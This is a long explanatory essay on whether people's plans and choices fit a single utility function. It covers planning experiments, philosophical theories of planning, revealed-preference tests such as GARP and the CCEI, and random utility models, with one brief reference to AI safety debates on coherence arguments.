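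Past rewards also led people to make worse choices. One move cost 20 pence but led to a box from which they could collect 140. With at least two moves left, participants made this move 90% of the time, which was sensible. With only one move left, they still made it about 40% of the time, even though it lost them 20 pence and the other move would have earned them 20. This looks like interference from one of the brain's simpler controllers.

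These results count against both the exact reading and the approximate reading, the latter because the errors are consistently biased toward avoiding large losses. They fit the corrected reading well. Everyone in the task presumably wanted more money, so we can call ignoring 140 pence further along the route a mistake without first checking whether it spoils the fit to a utility function. But the experimenters chose the payoffs, so this is evidence about how people pursue a goal they have been given.

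Pruning may also vary with mood. Participants with more symptoms of depression, though all within the healthy range, were more likely to stop searching at large losses. If low mood causes this, Maria might reject retraining when she feels low, because she doesn't consider what comes after the lost salary, and accept it when she feels better, even though she wants the same things both times.

### Planning when thinking is costly

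Pruning looks less like a mistake if thinking has a price. A sensible planner would then try to maximise

expected reward of the chosen plan − (cost per step of thought × number of steps)

This gives her a further decision problem, because she has to choose what to think about next and when to stop.

Thoughts are hard to observe, so psychologists have tested this idea with a game in which people must look up each payoff before they can use it. In one version, 95 participants moved a cartoon spider three steps across a web. Each spot on the web hid −10, −5, +5 or +10 points. Participants could click on spots to reveal the points before they moved, but each click made them wait three seconds.

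The best strategy in this version is roughly to keep exploring the route that looks best so far and stop once it is far enough ahead. Participants clicked on a best-looking route 81.5% of the time, compared with about 52% for random clicking. On average, they earned about 0.9 points less per round than they could have with the same number of clicks, and about 4.9 points more than a random clicker. They responded less than an ideal searcher would to how far ahead the leading route was.

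Participants also changed their strategy when the game changed. If the large payoffs could only be at the start of a route, they tended to check the first spot on every route. If the large payoffs could only be at the end, they followed a route to its end and ignored small losses on the way. When they could click anywhere and the largest payoffs were at the end, they often started there and worked backwards. Their main systematic departure from the ideal was that they tended to start from the beginning when this had no advantage. In seven of eight versions, a model of the ideal searcher predicted their clicks better than any combination of standard shortcuts.

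People appear to plan better here than in Huys and colleagues' experiment, where they kept pruning even though it lost them money. One likely reason is that revealed payoffs stayed on the screen here, so nobody had to remember them. Maria has no such display when choosing a career, and she can't practise the choice 25 times with a score after each attempt. However, there is some evidence from outside the laboratory: *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* reports that players think longer when further thought is worth more.

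The experimenters set the value of the points in the spider game, but they used each participant's clicks to estimate how much weight that person gave to the effort of thinking. Even a very limited search looks ideal if that weight is high enough. But the model uses a single number per person to predict which spots she clicks, in what order and when she stops, so its predictions could still be wrong, and it did fail to predict the habit of starting from the beginning. These results come close to supporting the approximate reading if we count the effort of thinking among the things people care about. Otherwise, they support the corrected reading, with limited search as the thing to be corrected.

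### Planning alongside rules of thumb

People may also plan less when a rule of thumb already gives them an answer. Lepauvre and Kiebel (2026) tested this in a draft paper, *Planning and preferences*, by reanalysing an earlier experiment with 40 participants.

On each trial, a participant saw an offer of 1 to 4 points and could accept or reject it. Accepting used 1 or 2 units of energy, and rejecting added 1 unit, up to 6. The amount of energy needed to accept stayed the same for four trials, and participants knew both the current amount and the next one. Accepting a small offer now could leave no energy for a large one later, so participants had to plan to do well.

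Lepauvre and Kiebel calculated the long-run value in points of accepting and of rejecting in each of 448 situations. They then modelled each participant's tendency to accept as

b × (value of accepting − value of rejecting) + leanings for the offer, the energy level and the prices

where b measures how strongly the calculated values affect the choice. They call the leanings "preferences", but these are tendencies to accept or reject in certain circumstances, so they differ from preferences in the sense of comparing outcomes.

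The model that combined planning with leanings fitted better than either alone. Participants rejected offers of 1 and 2 points, and accepted offers of 3 and 4, more often than they would have by following the calculated values alone. With full energy, they accepted almost any offer. The calculated values had more influence when the leanings were weak, and people responded faster when the leanings were strong. We would expect both results if people skip some of the planning when they have a strong leaning.

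The leanings also seem to suit the game. Those for energy and offer size improved the fit most, while those for price improved it little. Lepauvre and Kiebel also calculated how a planner would score if it ignored one feature of the game. Ignoring energy lowered the score most, followed by ignoring the offer, while ignoring prices lowered it little. People may have learned rules of thumb about the features that matter.

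If the leanings are rules of thumb, the study supports the corrected reading, because one utility function, measured in points, would fit people's choices once we removed the effect of those rules. But some participants may have enjoyed accepting a large offer, in which case the leaning is part of what they wanted and correcting it would be a mistake. We could tell these explanations apart by looking at how people prepare. Someone who enjoys taking 4-point offers should save extra energy for them, whereas a rule of thumb would take effect only once the offer appeared. None of the models in the draft includes the extra enjoyment, so the draft doesn't show which explanation is right.

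### Can whole plans be ranked by expected value?

Maria has no points table, so to rank her plans by expected value (the same weighted average as expected utility), she has to supply the values herself. Even then, it isn't obvious that plans can be ranked this way. The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that the instruction to choose the plan with the highest expected value makes no sense outside small, artificial problems.

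He first argues that we cannot just rank single acts. Suppose someone has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver with a truck built to carry one ton. If she compares single trips, the best one may be to carry both loads at once and risk damaging the springs. But if she has time for two trips, it is better to take the gold on one and the silver on the other. Neither of these would be the best single trip, but each is worth making because it is part of a good plan.

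But people can always add to a plan. Suppose Maria values the teaching plan at 10, the management plan at 8, and repainting her kitchen at 5. The plan "go into management and repaint the kitchen" is worth 13. It still competes with teaching, because she can't do both jobs, and it has the higher value. "Teach and repaint the kitchen" is worth 15, but "go into management, repaint the kitchen and learn Italian" might be worth 20. As long as there is something else worth doing, every plan has a competitor with a higher value. If Maria should adopt a plan only when no competitor has a higher value, she should never adopt any.

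Pollock argues that we shouldn't leave the kitchen out of the comparison just because it has nothing to do with her job. Moving the gold and moving the silver were also unrelated goals, he says, and combining them was the right thing to do.

This is a good argument against telling people to find the best plan, but not against a utility function. The plans in the example have values of 8, 10, 13, 15 and 20, so we can compare any two of them. There is no largest whole number either, but whole numbers still have an order.

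A defender of maximising can also reply that we should compare complete *policies* instead of fragments of plans. A policy specifies what to do in every situation for the rest of a person's life, including whether and when to paint the kitchen, so nobody can add painting the kitchen to it. A person can follow only one policy, so it makes sense to ask which of any two has the higher expected value. Lepauvre and Kiebel used a method of this kind to find the best choice in each of their 448 situations.

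Pollock answers that no real agent could construct such a policy for its whole life. An agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of the world would have to plan for 2³⁰⁰ situations, or about 10⁹⁰. He cites an estimate that the universe contains only 10⁷⁸ elementary particles. A policy for a smaller problem is manageable, but adding goals or actions may change which policy is best, so the original difficulty returns.

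Pollock adds a puzzle that people find easy. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. You get $100 for each block removed, and each press costs $2. Half the blocks are greasy, and the arm removes those only one time in ten. You have 300 chances to press, and between presses you can pay $1 to look at the table. Everyone Pollock asked quickly gave the best plan, which is to press each button once and never look. The first press on a block has a 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 chance of success, so it is worth $55 − $2 = $53. A block that is still there after one press must be greasy, so a second press is worth only $10 − $2 = $8. A complete policy for the puzzle would have to cover more than 10⁷⁴⁴ states of knowledge.

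Pollock concludes from this that people can find good plans without constructing policies. Like Kim's point about the donkey, this is evidence against the claim that people have a complete ranking in their heads, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a complete ranking could describe their choices.

His own proposal is to evaluate changes to a *master plan*, which combines all the plans that an agent has adopted but not yet carried out. If M is Maria's master plan and M′ is the same plan after some change, the change is worth

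EV(M′) − EV(M)

and she should make it if this is positive. Unlike a policy, a master plan covers only the situations that she has already planned for. She can go on improving it for as long as she lives, without ever reaching a best version.

On this view, the value of a small plan depends on the master plan it is added to. A flat next to the hospital is a good addition to Maria's master plan if she is going into management there, but a poor one if she is going to teach across town. Her ranking of two flats may reverse when her career plan changes, even though her utilities stay the same. An experimenter who asked only about flats could mistake this reversal for inconsistency.

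Pollock's theory is mainly about how an agent should choose. Applied to people, it fits the corrected reading best. Maria would rank whole master plans by a single measure, but she would compare only the changes she has thought of, so her final plan would depend partly on which ideas came to her first. The theory doesn't support the exact reading, because two people with identical utilities could follow Pollock's rule perfectly and end up with different master plans.

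It is doubtful that people compare plans this way. In his review of Pollock's 2006 book *Thinking about Acting*, Morton points out that someone choosing a paperback at an airport would apparently have to fit each book into a structured plan, then judge that plan within an outline for a large part of her life. Taking account of one's limits can demand more thinking than ignoring them. Pollock addresses this by letting the long-term plan stay vague and keeping it as long as its results are good enough. But Morton sees no argument that this is the best compromise, and he notes that people also make mistakes when they follow intricate procedures. The pruning experiments strengthen his worry, because participants missed part of the value in sequences of at most eight moves.

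### Choosing goals along with actions

Pollock's planner starts with utilities and looks for plans that serve them. In an account by the philosophers Paul Thagard and Elijah Millgram, people instead settle on their goals and actions together. Thagard calls this inference to the best plan, by analogy with how scientists accept the theory that best explains the evidence as a whole.

On this account, two elements of a plan *cohere* if one helps bring about the other, as a teaching course helps Maria become a teacher. They conflict if they are hard or impossible to combine. A person tries to find the set of actions and goals that fits together best. Some goals start with priority because the person wants them for their own sake, but she can downgrade or even reject a goal that fits badly with the rest.

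Thagard's computer model represents each action and goal as a unit with an activation between −1 and 1. Actions and goals that cohere raise each other's activation, and those that conflict lower it. Goals wanted for their own sake receive extra activation. The program adjusts the activations until they settle, then accepts the actions and goals above zero and rejects those below.

In one example, an academic has a job offer from another university. He wants to advance science, keep his family happy and be happy himself. Moving would bring prestige, money, excitement and good colleagues, while staying would be more comfortable. The program selects moving, and comfort gets a much lower activation than the other goals because it conflicts with excitement. If he wants comfort for himself and his family for its own sake, the program selects staying.

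In expected utility theory, the values of outcomes determine the value of a plan. Here, how someone feels about a plan also affects how much she values its outcomes. As Maria warms to teaching, long summer holidays may come to matter more to her and a manager's salary less. The values we would use to explain her choice would then be partly a result of making it, which is a case of constructed preference. A new option could also change how much she cares about a goal, and so reverse her choice between two existing plans.

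This supports the local reading. Once the network has settled, it ranks the plans available to the academic, but her goals could have different weights in a different decision next month. The evidence for the account is thin. Her case is a simulation in which Thagard set the strengths of the links by hand, so it shows only that people could choose this way. A fairer test would ask people how much they care about each goal before they know their options, and again shortly before they choose. If their ratings shifted to favour the plan they were about to choose, that would support the account.

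In his review of the philosopher Michael Bratman's 2018 book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Millgram argues that if people can adopt a goal because it coheres with the goals they already have, we should expect them to do so all the time. Practical reasoning would then look very different from the usual picture of finding means to fixed ends.

### Plans that limit what people reconsider

Bratman's theory is about what happens after someone adopts a plan. Plans usually start out sketchy, and the person fills in the details later. Meanwhile, the plan rules some options out of consideration. In Millgram's example, Timna plans to spend the next two hours studying, so she doesn't need to think about films, the gym or picking up a shift at a restaurant.

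Bratman thinks plans work because people hold themselves to certain norms. Stanford News' *Humans make plans to gain autonomy over their lives, Stanford scholar says* illustrates these norms with Anna, who has a toothache. Consistency requires that her dentist visit not clash with another appointment. Coherence requires her to arrange a way to get there, such as a taxi. Stability gives her a reason not to drop the visit once she has made these arrangements. Horty and Pollack's *Evaluating new options in the context of existing plans* (2001) builds on Bratman's framework with a theory of choice in which an agent evaluates a new option against its existing plans, much as Pollock recommends.

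*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026), a conference abstract, criticises Bratman for separating the choice of an end from the choice of means. On his view, forming an intention settles what to aim for and raises the question of how to get there. But a model-based planner works out the value of an end by simulating the route to it, so it chooses the two together. This seems right about how people reach a decision, since Maria could hardly choose teaching without thinking about the course fees. The criticism is weaker against the claim that a plan limits later thinking, because the abstract relies on tasks in which people make a short series of choices and have no reason to stick with a plan for months.

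Bratman originally argued for sticking with plans on the grounds that people have limited time and attention and cannot reconsider everything. But if Maria can see that reconsidering would lead to a better result on this occasion, it seems stubborn to stick with her plan merely because doing so is usually a good policy. Bratman suggests that judging everything by the results of general policies may suit the design of an artificial planner better than it suits reflective people. In his later work he adds that planning is part of governing one's own life, which gives people who care about self-government a reason to follow through each time. Millgram doubts that most people care about it very much, since they long to be swept away by passion, have children, and use their phones to rearrange their plans by the minute.

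Adopted plans make it harder to infer people's preferences from what they do. Suppose Maria has accepted a place on a teaching course, and a letter arrives about a management job that she would have taken a month ago. She throws it away without thinking about it. We can't conclude that she now prefers teaching to this job, because she hasn't compared them. Her behaviour also differs from that of people who abandon a plan as a tempting reward comes near, because she keeps her plan and doesn't consider the new option.

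To find out more, someone would have to persuade her to compare teaching with management. If she then took the management job, that would fit the corrected reading, on which she had a ranking all along and her plan merely kept her from consulting it. If she stayed with teaching because following through matters to her, a utility function could still fit, but only if we treat "management" and "management after deciding to teach" as different outcomes. Bratman's appeal to self-government gives a reason to think this redescription is fair. But if she would have stuck with whichever plan she adopted first, and couldn't say what was better about it, then her ranking came from the order of events, as we would expect on the local reading.

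## Testing choices for an underlying utility function

A test of Maria's choices has to start with a description of her outcomes. If choosing management on a rainy day can count as a different outcome from choosing it on a dry day, some utility function fits whatever she does.

### Utility functions that fit anything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a debate about whether advanced AI systems would have goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises it: whatever someone does, there is a utility function that rates that history of behaviour above every other. If h stands for a complete history of Maria's life, one such function is

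u(h) = 1 if h is what she actually does, and 0 otherwise.

However a person behaves, she perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 if she does whatever she in fact does in each situation. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, which also has a utility function of this kind.

Money pumps don't rule these functions out, because someone who pays to end up back where they started may have wanted what happened along the way. AI Impacts imagines an airline telling a traveller that it has money-pumped her. She has less money and is back where she started, but she isn't worried, because she wanted the trip.

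So some utility function fits Maria's behaviour, but one also fits the twitching creature's. We can write Maria's function down only after seeing what she does, and it doesn't predict what she will do next. The claim that a utility function fits someone's choices can be false only if we limit which differences between outcomes count.

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), the philosopher John Broome proposed a limit much like Gustafsson's, under which outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he goes to the mountains, because he thinks staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences no longer form a circle if "staying at home"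 and "staying at home after turning down the mountains" count as different outcomes. Broome's rule allows this if avoiding cowardice is a good enough reason for a preference. It's hard to think of a similar reason for caring about the wet Tuesday.

Broome used this to attack moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. Coherence rules out little until we know which outcomes count as the same, and on his rule we can't know that without judging some preferences irrational in themselves. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, replies that the argument has some force but doesn't refute moderate Humeanism.

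An experimenter can avoid that dispute by fixing in advance how outcomes are described. In the tests below, an outcome is an amount of each good or an amount of money in each account, and doesn't include the date or the weather. If a person fails a test, no utility function of those amounts fits her choices. A function of other features might still fit them, and whether that excuses her failure depends on what those features are.

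### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Suppose Maria has $10 a week to spend on apples and pears. In the first week an apple costs $1 and a pear $2, and she buys 2 apples and 4 pears. In the second week an apple costs $2 and a pear $1, and she buys 4 apples and 2 pears.

In the first week, the second basket would have cost 4 × $1 + 2 × $2 = $8. She could have bought it and spent the remaining $2 on more fruit, but she chose the first basket. In the second week, the first basket would have cost 2 × $2 + 4 × $1 = $8, but she chose the second. If she always prefers more fruit to less, her first choice implies that she gets more utility from the first basket and her second choice implies the opposite, so no utility function over baskets fits both choices.

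Economists state the general condition in terms of *revealed preference*. Let xᵢ be the bundle that a person buys at prices pᵢ, and let pᵢ·xⱼ be the cost of bundle xⱼ at those prices. Then xᵢ is *directly revealed preferred* to xⱼ if

pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ

which means that she could have afforded xⱼ when she bought xᵢ. The preference is *strict* if xⱼ would have cost less. She can also reveal a preference through a chain, by choosing x₁ when she could afford x₂, and x₂ when she could afford x₃. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, directly or through a chain, then xⱼ is not directly and strictly revealed preferred to xᵢ.

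Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of budget choices fits a continuous utility function that increases with the amount of every good if and only if the choices satisfy GARP. The function must be increasing because one that gave every basket the same number would fit any choices.

Now suppose Maria had bought 4 apples and 3 pears in the first week, and 3 apples and 4 pears in the second. Each basket costs $10, but it would have cost $11 in the week when she bought the other. She could never have afforded the basket she didn't buy, so her choices don't conflict and GARP holds. Afriat's theorem then guarantees a utility function, and in this case it's easy to write one down:

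u = the smaller of (apples + 2 × pears) and (2 × apples + pears)

In the first week, apples + 2 × pears is the amount she spends, so no affordable basket can score above 10, and hers scores 10. The same holds in the second week with the other expression. Many other functions fit too, and two choices are too few to tell which of them, if any, describes her.

### Measuring how far choices fall short

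A single mistake can violate GARP, so the axiom tests only whether choices fit a utility function exactly. Afriat therefore proposed the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how close choices come to satisfying GARP. For a given fraction e, we treat Maria as preferring her basket only to baskets that cost at most e times what she spent. The CCEI is the largest e at which her choices satisfy GARP.

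In the example where Maria's choices fail the test, each basket cost $8 when she spent $10 on the other. If we count only $8 of each budget, the other basket no longer costs less than the amount we count, so her choices no longer conflict. They conflict again if we count any more than $8, so her CCEI is 0.8. Economists usually take this to mean that she wastes up to 20% of her budget through inconsistency.

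There are other ways to score the same two choices:

| Index | What it measures | Perfect score | Maria's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCEI | Share of each budget we can count before choices conflict | 1 | 0.8 |
| Houtman–Maks index | Largest share of the choices that fit together | 1 | 0.5 |
| Money pump index | Average share of spending that a trader could extract from a conflicting pair | 0 | 0.2 |
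| Minimum cost index | Cheapest set of revealed preferences to ignore, as a share of total spending | 0 | 0.1 |

For the money pump index, the trader buys each basket in the week when it costs $8 and sells it to Maria for the $10 she is willing to pay in the other week. The trader makes a profit of $4 on the $20 that Maria spends.

The indices can disagree. Suppose Maria made 48 more choices that were fully consistent with each other and with either one of these two. Her CCEI would still be 0.8, because it depends on the worst conflict, but her Houtman–Maks index would rise to 0.98. In practice, the choice of index seems to matter less than this example suggests. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, calculated all four indices for 1,055 people and found an average correlation of about 0.81 between them.

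### Why a high score may mean little

A CCEI of 0.95 can be weak evidence of consistency, because some sets of budgets are so undemanding that almost anyone would get it. Choices can conflict only if the budgets cross. If Maria's prices stayed the same and only her income changed, from $10 to $20, she couldn't violate GARP whatever she bought, as long as she spent all the money, because her second basket would always cost more than she had in the first week.

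Even when budget lines cross, the test may be weak. Someone with no preferences who picked a random point on each of Maria's two original budget lines would pass eight times in nine. The first basket would be affordable in the second week only if it contained at most 3⅓ apples, which happens a third of the time. The second would be affordable in the first week only if it contained at most 3⅓ pears, which also happens a third of the time. A violation requires both, so it happens one time in nine.

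In 1987 Stephen Bronars suggested simulating such random choosers on the same budgets that the real participants face. If the simulated choosers score almost as well as the real participants, the real scores are not evidence of a utility function. With enough crossing budgets, the two groups' scores differ clearly. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with 22 budgets, only 1.5% of the simulated choosers had a CCEI above 0.9, whereas the real participants averaged 0.941.

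### Budget experiments with money

Choi, Kariv and colleagues ran the best-known large test, reported in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014). They recruited 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant saw a budget line and clicked on it to choose how to divide points between two accounts. The slope of the line set how many points in one account she had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, the computer picked one round and one of the two accounts at random, and she received money for the points in that account.

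The CCEI averaged 0.881. Students and staff at Berkeley had averaged 0.954 in an earlier experiment with the same kind of task, even though they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves. In the Dutch sample, people with high incomes scored 3.3 percentage points higher than people with low incomes, and young people scored 5.1 points higher than old people.

Choi and colleagues also compared the scores with household wealth. Households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had, on average, 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and occupation. Adding income from earlier years hardly changed the result. They concluded that the score reflects decision-making ability that matters well outside the experiment. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the scores measure more than how carefully people used the mouse during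 the experiment.

A person can have a high CCEI without choosing sensibly. Someone who puts every point in the first account, whatever it costs, has a CCEI of 1, because she maximises the points in that account. But the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever the first is more expensive, she could have the same chance of winning more money by choosing the second. Only 29 participants chose the same end of the line almost every time, but milder versions of this mistake were common.

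To detect them, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data, with the accounts and prices swapped. A person who cares only about amounts of money and their probabilities should be as happy with the mirror image as with the original. Maria's two conflicting baskets would be such a pair if the apples and pears were points in two equally likely accounts. Her first choice would put more points in the more expensive account, and its mirror image would be her second choice, so the first choice alone would lower her score to 0.8. With the mirror images included, the Dutch average fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

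### The same people in a supermarket

If the score reflects a general ability, people who choose consistently in an experiment should also do so when they shop. Chen and colleagues checked this with a retailer that has more than 400 supermarkets in southern China. Of the customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in each of 24 consecutive months, 1,055 came to a nearby store for an experiment like the Dutch one.

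Chen and colleagues treated each month of supermarket data as one budget. They added up the kilograms of meat and of vegetables that a customer bought, and calculated the average price per kilogram that she faced for each. This gave 24 budget choices per person to compare with the 22 from the experiment.

| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| No GARP violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Average CCEI | 0.941 | 0.946 |
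| Simulated random choosers with CCEI above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| People who clearly beat a shuffled version of themselves | 77% | 23% |

The exact reading fails for most people in both settings. The averages look equally good in both, but the two settings differ greatly in the last row. For that row, Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets but shuffled the shares of spending she gave to the two goods, so her January shares might be paired with July's prices. They counted her as an approximate utility maximiser if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions had a higher CCEI than her real choices.

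This test is harder to pass than a comparison with uniformly random choices. A shopper who always spends about 60% of her food money on meat will have a high CCEI, since fixed shares maximise a simple utility function. But if her shares vary slightly from month to month for reasons unrelated to prices, shuffling them barely changes her CCEI, so she fails the test. In most of the supermarket data, the month-to-month changes aren't clearly responses to price.

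People's scores in the two settings were also almost uncorrelated on all four indices. About 23% of people were approximate maximisers in the shop, whether or not they were approximate maximisers in the experiment.

Part of the explanation may be that the supermarket scores are unreliable. Among 938 customers with four years of records, scores from one pair of years correlated at only 0.11 to 0.19 with scores from the other pair, so they can't be expected to correlate strongly with other measures. Still, with 1,055 people, even a correlation of 0.1 would have been easy to detect. The result is evidence against a single ability that governs consistency everywhere, but it is compatible with the link to wealth if managing money is more like the experiment than buying vegetables is.

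Seasonal changes account for very little of the shoppers' inconsistency. They could have mattered because the analysis counts a kilogram of vegetables as the same outcome in every month, although vegetables may be fresher in spring, and people did shift towards them then. Chen and colleagues compared the drop in CCEI from combining two seasons with the drop from combining two random halves of the same months. The largest gap between the two drops was about 0.003.

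A supermarket is also a poor place to look for deliberate choice. Many customers buy the same cut of pork every week out of habit, and these purchases can't be distinguished in the records from ones that someone thought about. Low scores there may be weak evidence of how Maria chooses a career.

The type of choice seems to matter even when people are paying attention. In a second experiment, 302 customers divided money between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes, all on similar screens. Scores on the three tasks had correlations of 0.25 to 0.41. But 86% of people scored better with their actual choices than with those choices shuffled in the risky task, and only 44% did in the ham and tomatoes task.

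Chen and colleagues suspect that the correlations between tasks come partly from rules of thumb that suit this kind of screen. About a quarter of the participants chose options near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the risky task, 45% also did it when sharing money with a stranger, compared with 20% of everyone else. A person who prefers the middle of a screen could look consistent in both tasks for reasons unrelated to how she values money or other people.

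### Some utility function or expected utility

GARP tests for any increasing utility function over the amounts in the accounts. Expected utility is a stronger requirement. If three accounts are equally likely to pay out, a person who puts x₁, x₂ and x₃ in them must choose as if she were maximising

⅓u(x₁) + ⅓u(x₂) + ⅓u(x₃)

with the same function u for every account and every budget. The CCEI extends easily to this case. We count a smaller and smaller part of each budget until a function of this form fits.

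Experiments with two accounts are a weak test of expected utility. In *Ever since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) simulated people who chose at random, except that their choices never conflicted with preferring better chances of more money. More than 80% of these simulated people scored above 0.9 for expected utility with two accounts, compared with a little over 20% with three. This is a reason for caution about expected utility results from two-account surveys, such as the three that *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) reanalyses.

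Dembo and colleagues gave 168 students 50 budgets each, with three equally likely accounts. They scored every student against three requirements of increasing strictness. The share scoring above 0.95 was

- 63.1% for fitting some utility function,
- 28.0% for fitting one that also respects the equal chances, so that a person never puts more in a dearer account than in a cheaper one,
- 16.1% for fitting expected utility.

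For 85% of students, the shortfall from a perfect score on the middle requirement was larger than the extra shortfall for expected utility. The independence axiom therefore accounted for a small part of expected utility's failure in these choices, although economists since Allais have mostly blamed it for such failures.

Under the middle requirement, it is a mistake to put more tokens in the more expensive of two equally likely accounts. This gives the corrected reading the independent definition of "mistake" that it needs. The student could have swapped the two amounts, kept the same chances and had money left over. It's difficult to see what she would gain by refusing to swap, unless she was superstitious about one of the accounts.

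Three accounts also make it possible to look for circular preferences like the car buyer's, because budget choices among three goods can form a circle in which no two bundles directly contradict each other. With only two goods, every circle includes a contradictory pair. Every student who violated GARP had at least one such pair, so circular preferences like the car buyer's can't completely explain any of these students' violations.

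#### When the chances are unknown

Maria doesn't know the probability that she will enjoy teaching. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) applied the same tests to an experiment closer to her situation. David Ahn and colleagues had collected the data for a 2014 paper, from 154 people who each faced 50 budgets with three accounts. Participants knew that the second account had a one-third chance of paying out and that the first and third shared the remaining two-thirds, but not how it was divided between them.

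In this setting someone can fit a utility function perfectly and still violate expected utility. Suppose a person makes these two choices, each costing 11:

| Prices of accounts 1, 2 and 3 | Tokens in accounts 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 |

Each allocation would have cost 13 at the other prices, so she could never have afforded the one she didn't choose, and GARP holds. But in the first row she buys more of account 2 than of account 1, although account 1 is cheaper. If she has fixed beliefs about the chances, this makes sense only if she thinks account 1 has less than a one-third chance. By the same reasoning, the second row implies that she thinks account 3 has less than a one-third chance. The two chances must add up to two thirds, so no single set of probabilities fits both choices. She seems to be avoiding the accounts with unknown chances, a pattern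 that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961 and that economists call *ambiguity aversion*.

One real participant almost always put nearly equal amounts in the two uncertain accounts, so it hardly mattered which one paid out. This person scored 0.943 for fitting some utility function and 0.660 for fitting expected utility.

Across all participants, unknown chances did not make people noticeably less consistent:

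| | Known chances (168 people) | Unknown chances (154 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit to some utility function | 16.1% | 13.0% |
| Median CCEI for some utility function | 0.968 | 0.964 |
| Perfect fit to expected utility | 0% | 0% |
| Above 0.95 for expected utility | 16.1% | 14.3% |

This time, many people seemed to fail expected utility because they treated unknown chances differently from known ones. When Dembo and colleagues allowed for utility functions that do this, 68.2% of people scored above 0.9, compared with 28.6% for expected utility. For 80 of the 154 people, this allowance closed more than half of the gap between their expected utility score and a perfect one. Simulated people who made unsystematic errors gained less from the same allowance, so it probably captured something real about how the participants chose.

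Ambiguity aversion conflicts with the claim that people average utilities over outcomes using one set of probabilities, but it is compatible with the weaker claim that a person has a ranking of the available allocations. In both experiments, the typical participant's choices come close to fitting such a ranking, but exact fits are rare.

### How similar are budgets to plans?

Dividing tokens between accounts counts as deliberate here because participants look at what each allocation could pay, and most of them respond when the prices change. But they may compare the allocations very little. One student in the experiment with known chances spent about the same amount on each of the three accounts in every round. These choices fit expected utility with a logarithmic u almost perfectly, but they also fit the rule "spend a third on each", which someone could follow without considering how much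 they would enjoy any of the payoffs. Choi and colleagues accept that people may look consistent because they use simple rules for a complicated problem, and that the ranking we infer may then differ from their real one.

A budget task also leaves out the search for options. Every possible allocation is on the screen, so nobody can fail to think of the best one, as Maria might fail to think of the café. High scores therefore measure only how well people compare options in front of them.

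The assumption that more is always better is safe for money but doubtful for careers. Maria may want some responsibility but not too much. If the tester assumes she always wants more, her choices could violate GARP even though a utility function that peaks at a moderate amount fits them perfectly.

We can drop prices and quantities and ask Maria to choose between whole plans two at a time. Her choices then fit a ranking if they never go round in a circle. But she has few plans, which makes this a weak test. With three plans there are three pairs and eight possible patterns of choice, and only two of those are circular, so someone who chose by tossing a coin would pass 75% of the time. With ten plans there would be 45 pairs, and a coin-tosser would have about a one in ten million chance of passing. But Maria would have to imagine ten careers well enough to compare them, and most of her answers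 would be about lives she has no intention of leading.

A compromise is to offer her jobs that differ only in salary and holiday, with a different price for a day off each time. This is a budget task about something she has to decide anyway, and fifty such questions would test GARP well. However, every question would have the same form. In the experiment that Kim discusses, students valued holiday more when they named a salary than when they picked a job. They could pass GARP on fifty questions of each kind, but with a different utility function for each kind.

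## Separating random error from real inconsistency

A low CCEI shows that a person's choices conflict, but not why. Suppose Maria picks teaching over management on Monday, management over the café on Tuesday and the café over teaching on Wednesday. She may have a circular preference, she may have a single ranking and have made a mistake on Wednesday, or her tastes may have changed during the week. People often answer the same question differently the second time, so one cycle is weak evidence of a circular preference.

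### Random utility and the logit rule

Economists usually handle this with a *random utility model*, in which utilities, or the person's perception of them, vary from one choice to the next. Maria chooses teaching over management whenever

u(teaching) + ε₁ > u(management) + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are random amounts that change each time she chooses. One common assumption about these amounts leads to the *logit rule*:

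P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here β is the person's sensitivity to utility. At β = 0 she might as well toss a coin, and at a very high β she almost always picks the better plan. At β = 1 the rule gives:

| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better plan |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

The probability of a choice depends only on β times the utility gap between the options. If Maria picks teaching over management 88% of the time, she might like it much better but choose less carefully, or she might like it a little better and choose carefully.

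Now suppose teaching has a utility of 2, management 1 and the café 0, with β = 1. The chance that Maria picks teaching over management, management over the café and the café over teaching is 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so Maria would produce a cycle about one time in eight even though her ranking is fixed.

Asking Maria to make each choice repeatedly helps, because under the logit rule her *majority* choices can't form a cycle. If she usually picks teaching over management and management over the café, the utility gap between teaching and the café is the sum of the other two gaps, so she should pick teaching over the café even more reliably.

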